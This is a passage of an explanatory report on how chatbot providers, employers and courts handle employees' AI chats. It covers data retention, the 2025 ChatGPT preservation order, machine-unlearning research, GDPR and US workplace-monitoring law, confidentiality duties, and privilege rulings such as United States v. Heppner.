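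Anthropic's version does not cover the ordinary chat windows of Claude Team and Enterprise. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that data from its most capable models be kept for 30 days so that it could look for misuse across several requests, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Businesses objected, and some, including Microsoft, restricted their staff's use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account instead. The 30-day rule still applied to Claude Fable 5.2 in December, except for customers who used the new system or had Anthropic's express permission.

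Employees are most likely to benefit from zero retention when they use a chatbot their employer built on a provider's API. But the promise binds only the provider, so the employer's own software may still save every prompt.

### The preservation order of 2025

For over four months in 2025, a US court prevented OpenAI from deleting many users' chats. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations also sued. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and suspected that people who used it to get those articles might be especially likely to delete their chats.

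On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the output of paying API customers. OpenAI challenged the order, calling it an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users.

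In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said that the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero retention. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu, or API traffic under zero retention. A managed account therefore did not guarantee exemption, since Team, now called Business, was a managed plan. OpenAI said it stored the data separately, and that only a small legal and security team could access it to meet legal obligations.

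OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving output from accounts the two sides had agreed on.

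In October 2025, OpenAI said that it was still storing limited user data from April to September. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted in the weeks before the order were still within their 30 days. OpenAI gave no date for erasing the data, and the case was still awaiting a major ruling in November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If an American employee deleted a chat about a client from a personal account in June 2025, OpenAI may still have it.

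The news organisations also demanded a sample of ordinary ChatGPT logs, which is often confused with the preserved data. They first asked for 120 million conversations, then settled for 20 million. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant ones instead, but Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with users' identities removed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported in November. OpenAI said at the time that the sample came from personal accounts and covered December 2022 to November 2024.

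District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026), OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of such logs, so any one conversation was unlikely to be in the sample. But a de-identified log can still contain a confidential business plan, and the people who wrote the prompts had no say in whether the other side's lawyers could read them.

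OpenAI handed over the sample in December 2025, but the news organisations said it was too heavily redacted to use. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could have searched its data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) says they also alleged that OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the lawsuit.

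Both accusations bear on whether deletion works. If OpenAI deleted billions of outputs, as the news organisations claim, it was not secretly keeping everything. Their complaint is better evidence of this than a help page, since it comes from OpenAI's opponents. The alleged database, if it exists, would show why the exception for de-identified chats matters, because a copy that OpenAI had already separated from the user's account could survive when the user deleted the original.

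### Removing a conversation from a trained model

Anthropic says that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but that the data remains in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way. Where the law gives someone a right to erasure, the provider still needs a technical way to erase the data.

A provider can find and delete a stored chat, but a model trained on that chat doesn't hold it in one place that can be deleted. During training, each passage slightly changes many of the model's weights. Later passages change the same weights again, in ways that depend on the earlier changes, so the provider cannot simply subtract one conversation's contribution. The surest method is to retrain the model without the conversation, which is far too expensive to do for every request.

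Machine unlearning is the search for ways to remove data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To remove a record, the provider deletes it and retrains only the model that learned from it. This gives a strong guarantee that the record no longer affects the answers, but it suits chatbots poorly, because much of their ability comes from training one large model on all the data together.

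Most methods for making a language model forget information therefore adjust the finished model, for example by training it to be less likely to produce the unwanted text. To test such methods, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors in *TOFU* and taught a model 20 questions and answers about each. They then tried to make it forget some of these invented authors, and compared the result with a model that had never learned about them. None of the methods they tested removed the information effectively.

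A model can still contain information that it appears to have forgotten. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models after unlearning that was designed to preserve their other abilities. The models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When their weights were stored less precisely, a common way of making a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them undid much of its effect.

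A more robust approach is to train a new or partly scrambled model to imitate one that has been through unlearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that much of the hidden knowledge did not pass to the new model. On small test tasks, their best version resisted attempts to recover the knowledge as well as a model retrained without the data did, and used 60–80% of the computing power that retraining required. That is still far too much for one employee's request, so the method would be practical only if a provider handled many requests at once.

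In practice, people get most of the benefit of deleting a chat when the provider replaces the model. If the provider trains the new model from scratch without the deleted chats, the risk fades as the old one goes out of use. Deletion doesn't help if the same text reached the training data another way. If several managers pasted the same memo about a factory closure into their personal accounts and one deletes it, the others' copies can still be used for training.

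## What does the law require of employers, providers and employees?

Even when software settings let an employer read its employees' chats, the law may restrict it from doing so. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an employer needs a good reason and normally has to tell staff first. In the United States, the law usually lets an employer read anything on its own systems, although a few states require notice. Employees also have legal duties, which they can break by pasting a document into the wrong account.

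### Monitoring under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers all information about identifiable people. An employee's prompts in a managed account therefore count as personal data, and so does a record of how many messages the employee sent. An employer needs one of the GDPR's six lawful bases to collect either.

Consent is one of the six legal bases, but employers can rarely rely on it. It is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it, and few employees feel free to refuse their boss. In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that employees are almost never in a position to consent freely. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time. The support worker could not consent on behalf of the customer or the manager mentioned in her prompt.

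Private employers therefore usually rely on their "legitimate interests". The telephone company clearly has a legitimate interest in keeping customers' account numbers out of outside chatbots, but it must also show that its monitoring is necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work as well. An automatic alert for account numbers would probably pass this test, but letting managers browse everyone's chats would not. The company then has to weigh its interest against those of its employees, including what they could reasonably expect. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a municipality such as Eindhoven has to rely on a public task or a legal duty.

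The GDPR also limits how an employer can later use the data. An employer that records prompts to catch leaks cannot freely reuse them to appraise staff. Information about health, religion or union membership has extra protection, and an employer that stores every prompt will almost certainly collect some of it.

Employers must tell staff what they collect, why, and how long they keep it. The leading case concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer who had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer recorded his messages, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for using company resources privately. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. The Romanian courts had not established whether the employer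 had told him beforehand how far the monitoring went, or whether it could have achieved its aim without reading the messages. He knew that the company banned private use, but the ban did not by itself justify the monitoring. An employee who asks a personal question in a chatbot account managed by their employer is in a similar position.

If monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people, the employer must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. This is a written analysis of what the employer plans to do, whether it is necessary, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risk. An employer that runs every employee's chats through a scanner would very likely need one.

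### Works councils and private ChatGPT accounts

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the employer needs the council's agreement on some matters. This right, called co-determination, goes further than a right to information and consultation, according to Employment Law Worldview. It covers the introduction of technical devices designed to monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied it to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

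The Hamburg Labour Court had to decide in January 2024 whether this covered ChatGPT. According to Littler, a law firm that acted in the case, the employer had published intranet guidelines allowing staff to use generative AI through a web browser. Anyone who wanted to use ChatGPT had to open a private account and pay for it. The group works council asked for an interim injunction.

The court refused. According to SHRM, an association for personnel managers, it found that the guidelines only regulated how staff did their work, on which the council has no right of co-determination. It also found that private ChatGPT accounts were not a device for monitoring staff. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) stresses that ChatGPT was not installed on the company's devices and that employees used their own accounts. OpenAI recorded what they typed, but the employer couldn't see it.

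This reasoning would not protect an employer that buys managed accounts. ChatGPT Enterprise can rank employees by how many messages they send, so a court could hardly call it incapable of monitoring performance. The ruling makes private accounts the easier choice for an employer that wants to avoid negotiating with its works council, even though Hamburg's data protection commissioner had advised organisations the year before to provide work accounts. Customers whose data employees paste into private accounts have no works council to represent them. Other courts may disagree with the ruling, since it was an interim decision at the lowest level.

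French employers must consult their staff committee about new technology but do not need its agreement. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it had started to introduce before the consultation was over.

### The United Kingdom's guidance and consultation

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, with some changes, so British employers face much the same tests. In October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers. The ICO advises employers to choose the least intrusive method and avoid relying on consent, and it accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances. The ICO reported that most respondents to the draft found it clear, but just under half thought it left out relevant issues.

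The UK government's consultation on workplace monitoring technologies, *Make Work Pay* (2026), ran from 8 July to 30 September. It cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five employers in the regulator's 2023 research. Other estimates range from 20% to 85%, partly because researchers define monitoring differently.

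The government asked for views on three options:

- A statutory code of practice. Employees could not sue an employer just for ignoring it. But if they won another claim, such as unfair dismissal, a tribunal could adjust their compensation by up to 25% because the employer had unreasonably failed to follow the code.
- A legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring. The two sides would not have to reach agreement.
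- Guidance without legal force.

*UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the UK government was still considering the matter in early December. The government expressed no settled preference and did not rule out doing nothing.

The proposals would probably apply to workplace chatbots. The government defines monitoring technologies as digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers and their activities, which seems to include usage rankings and automatic alerts about prompts. A duty to consult would be harder to apply, because chatbots gain monitoring features after the employer has bought them. In 2026, for example, OpenAI documented a way for owners of ChatGPT Business workspaces to export a member's chats, but the employer had not introduced anything new. The government acknowledges that monitoring often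 arrives through pilots, updates and expansions in scope.

A code would probably help employees more than guidance would, because employers would have a financial reason to read it. It would still do little for someone who dislikes being watched but has not lost their job or suffered discrimination.

### The United States

American law gives employers much more freedom than European law does. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting other people's electronic communications, but makes an exception if one of the parties consents. An employer can usually obtain this consent through a handbook or login notice that tells staff it monitors its systems. Such consent is often enough to make monitoring lawful in the United States, although European regulators give it almost no weight.

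Employers do not have the same freedom with personal accounts. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a federal court in New York held that an employer had broken the law by reading a former employee's private email, even though he had left his login details saved on a work computer. A manager who finds an employee's personal ChatGPT account open on a work laptop would be unwise to read through it. Whether the same law covers chats is less certain, because Congress wrote it for messages between people.

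Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. Since May 2022, employers in New York have had to tell new employees in writing, obtain their acknowledgement and post a notice where staff can see it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $3,000 for a third. But the notice can be very general. An employer can tell staff that it may monitor all their internet use at any time, and need not mention chatbots or who reads the results.

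Since 2023, employees of larger businesses in California have been able to ask what personal data their employer holds, obtain a copy and request its deletion. Most other states' general privacy laws exclude employees' data.

Federal labour law also protects employees who discuss their pay or working conditions with one another, whether or not they have a union. An employee who complains only to a chatbot probably lacks this protection, because no colleague is involved.

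### What providers owe the people in a prompt

Under the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of their personal data and, in many cases, for its deletion. The controller must normally answer within a month. For a managed account, the employer is the main controller, so employees who want their chats must ask the employer, and the provider must help the employer respond. For a personal account, they ask the provider.

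Other people mentioned in a prompt have these rights too. The support worker's manager could ask the company for all the personal data it holds about the manager, and a search might find the worker's remark. The company would have to consider the worker's interests before releasing it and could remove her name, although the manager might easily guess who wrote it. In the UK, the company only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search, a limit Parliament wrote into law in 2025.

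The customer can ask the telephone company for his data. If the worker used a personal account, the customer could also ask OpenAI, but he would first have to know that she had used one, and OpenAI would have to find his name in someone else's chat. The company can also refuse to delete data it needs for a legal claim.

A model trained on personal data may itself fall under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in December 2024 that such models are not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each one by the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it. The EDPB also expects organisations that deploy another company's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. Few employers could do this thoroughly, but they can at least ask the provider and keep a record of the answer.

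Italy's data protection authority has taken the toughest action against chatbot providers. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million because, in its view, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not properly informed people, and had failed to notify it of the March 2023 bug that exposed chat titles. The decision shows what regulators object to, but OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the amount it finally pays may differ. In January 2025 the authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after they claimed that EU law did not apply to them. Both decisions concerned how providers treated the public, not how employers treated their staff.

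The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and in February 2024 it warned AI companies against quietly loosening their terms to use more customer data. But providers can often cite terms that users accepted in their defense. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued a user had no claim because it had told her in its terms that it might disclose prompts to third parties.

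### When pasting breaks a duty of confidentiality

Many employment contracts forbid employees to disclose confidential information to outsiders without permission, and a chatbot provider is an outsider. An employee who pastes an unpublished budget into a personal chatbot account can therefore break the contract, even if nobody at the provider reads the budget. If the employer provides a managed account and allows unpublished budgets in it, the employee has permission to paste the budget there.

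Some information needs more than the employer's permission.

| What the employee pastes | Into a personal account | Into a managed account |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own plans or code | Usually a breach | Allowed if the employer's rules permit it |
| Customers' personal data | Usually a breach, and may put the employer in breach of privacy law | Allowed if the employer has the right contract and the task requires the data |
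| A client's documents under a confidentiality agreement | Usually a breach | Depends on what the client agreed to |
| Patient records at an American hospital | A breach of federal health privacy rules | Allowed only if the provider has signed a special agreement |
| Documents under a court's protective order | Often a breach | Depends on the wording of the order |

In the EU, the UK and the United States, a trade secret keeps its legal protection only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Pasting one file into a chatbot would not normally end the protection, because the information does not become generally known. But if a company knows that its engineers put source code into personal chatbot accounts and does nothing, a competitor accused of stealing the code could argue that the company never treated it as secret. A contract that requires the provider to keep the data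 confidential makes that argument much weaker.

American hospitals must have a business associate agreement with a company before sharing patient data for it to process on their behalf. The agreement commits the company to federal health privacy rules, and an ordinary business subscription without one isn't enough. In Germany, doctors and lawyers can commit a crime by revealing their patients' or clients' secrets. Since 2017 they have been allowed to use outside service providers, but they must bind those providers to secrecy, which the standard terms of a personal account don't do.

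American lawyers must also consider their professional rules. The law firm Steptoe points to a growing number of ethics opinions, including one from the New York City Bar, that warn about putting clients' information into public AI tools. In a 2026 decision, a British immigration tribunal remarked that a lawyer who uploads confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain. That is an exaggeration, since other users cannot look up what someone typed, but a lawyer who ignores the remark could face disciplinary action.

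A recent American case shows that a business account does not always solve the problem. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark dispute with Airbnb, received the company's confidential files under a protective order. Under the order, anyone who intended to submit such files to an AI tool first had to certify in writing that they could delete the files, keep unauthorised people out and ensure a secure environment. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes how Tillman kept the files in a folder on his own drive and let OpenAI's Codex work with it through an account of Business level or higher. He argued that he had never uploaded anything.

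On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that Tillman had in effect submitted Airbnb's confidential files to the AI program by giving it access to them. She permanently barred him from using AI on the company's confidential material and ordered him to pay its reasonable expenses for arguing the sanctions motion, but refused to ban all his use of AI in the case. Tillman had admitted that he could not certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked. Most employees couldn't either, so anyone handling another company's documents should read the confidentiality agreement before connecting a folder to a chatbot.

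### When courts and authorities demand chats

Confidentiality agreements do not usually stop a court from demanding chats as evidence. In American civil lawsuits, each side can require the other to hand over relevant material before trial, a process called discovery. An employer may have to search its managed accounts, and an employee who sues may have to produce chats from a personal account. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve users' chats. This was unusual because the chats belonged to people with no part in the dispute.

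By September 2026, the Washington Post had counted 12 legal cases that used chat histories, according to *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026). The outcome of one business dispute that year depended partly on a chief executive's chats. The games company Krafton faced a possible payment of up to $250 million to the former owners of a studio it had bought, and its chief executive had asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying. He had deleted the chats, but a Delaware court still used them as evidence, according to Forte in *AI Just Made Your Company Fully Discoverable*.

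Lawyers have also started to advise employers to look for such material. *Judge*, published by the Connecticut business association CBIA, recommends that companies facing an employment claim request the employee's AI chats, because prompts often reveal more than the finished complaint. Employees' lawyers could likewise obtain an employer's chats. The Employer Handbook's *Claude, ChatGPT, and Privilege* gives the example of a personnel manager who pastes an employee's performance notes, complaints and leave records into a public chatbot to improve a dismissal memo.

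In most EU countries, a party to a lawsuit generally has to identify the document it wants, and discovery is much narrower than in the United States. English courts and employment tribunals can order broader disclosure of relevant documents, including electronic ones.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control in response to a valid order, wherever they store it. American authorities can therefore order an American provider to hand over chats it stores in Europe.

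### *United States v. Heppner*

Two American rules can let a party to a lawsuit withhold a conversation from its opponent. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In 2026, courts began to decide whether either rule applies to conversations with chatbots.

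Bradley Heppner was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, without his lawyers suggesting it. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. His lawyers argued that the government was not allowed to read them.

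The judge, Jed Rakoff (2026), disagreed in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*. Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and his lawyer. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and replies, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff also found that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, although he thought this was perhaps a closer question. Because Heppner had acted on his own initiative, the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which tells users that it cannot give any. Sharing the results with his lawyers later did not change this. The documents were not work product because the lawyers had neither prepared them nor asked for them. Even information that Heppner had received from his lawyers lost its protection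 when he typed it into Claude.

Rakoff's argument about confidentiality is open to doubt. He cited a policy from February 2025, when Anthropic trained on personal conversations only if users had opted in, but he did not discuss whether Heppner had. He also compared sharing information with Claude to sharing it with any other third party, but people routinely store privileged documents with cloud companies. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan's Supreme Court, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company builds AI for courts, have published a critique of the ruling, and an article from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association responds to it.

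Lawyers disagree about whether a managed account would have helped. Baker Botts suggests that a business contract guaranteeing confidentiality could supply what Heppner's account lacked. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the court's reasoning extends to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. The second view seems more convincing for an employee acting alone, because a contract does not make a chatbot a lawyer. An employee whose company's lawyers have told them to use the tool is better placed, because Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude could then count as the lawyer's agent.

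### Rulings that protected chats

*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that four civil courts ruled more generously in the first half of 2026. All four relied on the work product doctrine. People normally lose its protection only if they disclose the material to an opponent or make it much easier for an opponent to get.

Two of the cases involved employment. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a company asked for the chatbot prompts and replies of a woman suing it without a lawyer. According to Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?*, the company argued that protecting them would in effect treat chatbots as attorneys. The judge refused, reasoning that AI programs are tools and not adversaries. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court protected the employee's analysis but made him name any AI platform he had used for confidential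 material. It also banned entering such material into consumer AI tools unless the contract forbids the provider to train on the data or disclose it.

The other two rulings came a day apart in June 2026. In *Tate*, a Texas court protected material a company had prepared in ChatGPT because the state's rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", whether or not a lawyer was involved. The court still ordered the company to hand over pages that were not work product. In *Assini*, a man was representing himself, and his opponents subpoenaed OpenAI for his entire account. A New York judge quashed the subpoena and found that people can reasonably expect some privacy when they use these tools.

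Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* an outlier. That is fair for work product, but these rulings do not establish that attorney-client privilege covers a chat with Claude. Neither rule protects ordinary work, such as drafting a reply to a customer, because the employee isn't consulting a lawyer or preparing for a lawsuit. An employee who uses a managed account to prepare a claim against their employer may keep the legal protection, but the employer already has the text.

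The rulings may lead to more monitoring. Ogletree Deakins, which represents employers, suggests that companies may want to monitor employees' interactions with AI to protect privileged and confidential information. Companies also have a reason to keep more records, because on 3 December 2026 the US Justice Department told prosecutors in a memo to examine whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its staff and its AI systems did. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that prosecutors are to ask whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks. The memo creates no new legal obligations, but a cautious company may well decide to store prompts that it would otherwise have let the provider discard.

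Courts can also order providers that are being sued to release chats. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) describes how a federal judge ordered OpenAI to release conversations linked to a school shooting in Canada, with most redactions removed. OpenAI had tried to keep the conversations confidential.

### The support worker's message in each jurisdiction

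If the telephone company is in Germany and the support worker used her personal account, the company is probably responsible for the customer's data but has no contract with the provider that covers it. It would have to treat the message as a possible data breach and notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the message was unlikely to put the customer at risk. For a single complaint about a phone bill, an internal record might be enough. If she used a managed account under a proper contract, sending the complaint could be lawful, but including the account number would still be a problem, because the GDPR requires companies to use no more personal data than the task needs and the chatbot can write a polite reply without it.

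If the company had collected the prompt to look for leaks, it could not freely use her remark about the manager against her. But German labour courts do not automatically exclude evidence because an employer broke data protection law. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court allowed an employer to rely on video of suspected serious misconduct even if the recording had not fully complied with that law. A remark about a manager's mood is far less serious, so her interest in privacy should weigh more heavily.

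In the UK, the rules on the customer's data are nearly the same. Knowingly or recklessly disclosing personal data without the controller's consent is also a criminal offence, though prosecution over a clumsy attempt to answer a complaint seems very unlikely. If the company dismissed her over the remark, she could claim unfair dismissal provided she had worked there for two years, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. A tribunal would probably find it unreasonable to dismiss her for one irritable sentence.

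In the United States, the company could usually read the remark in a managed account and dismiss her for it, because most private employees have no general protection against unfair dismissal. In New York, the company should have told her about the monitoring, but if it hadn't, it would face a small penalty and she would not get her job back. The customer may be better protected than she is, since federal law requires telephone companies to safeguard certain information about their customers' accounts. If he sued the company over its handling of his complaint, his lawyers could ask for the whole conversation, including her reason for wanting a short reply.
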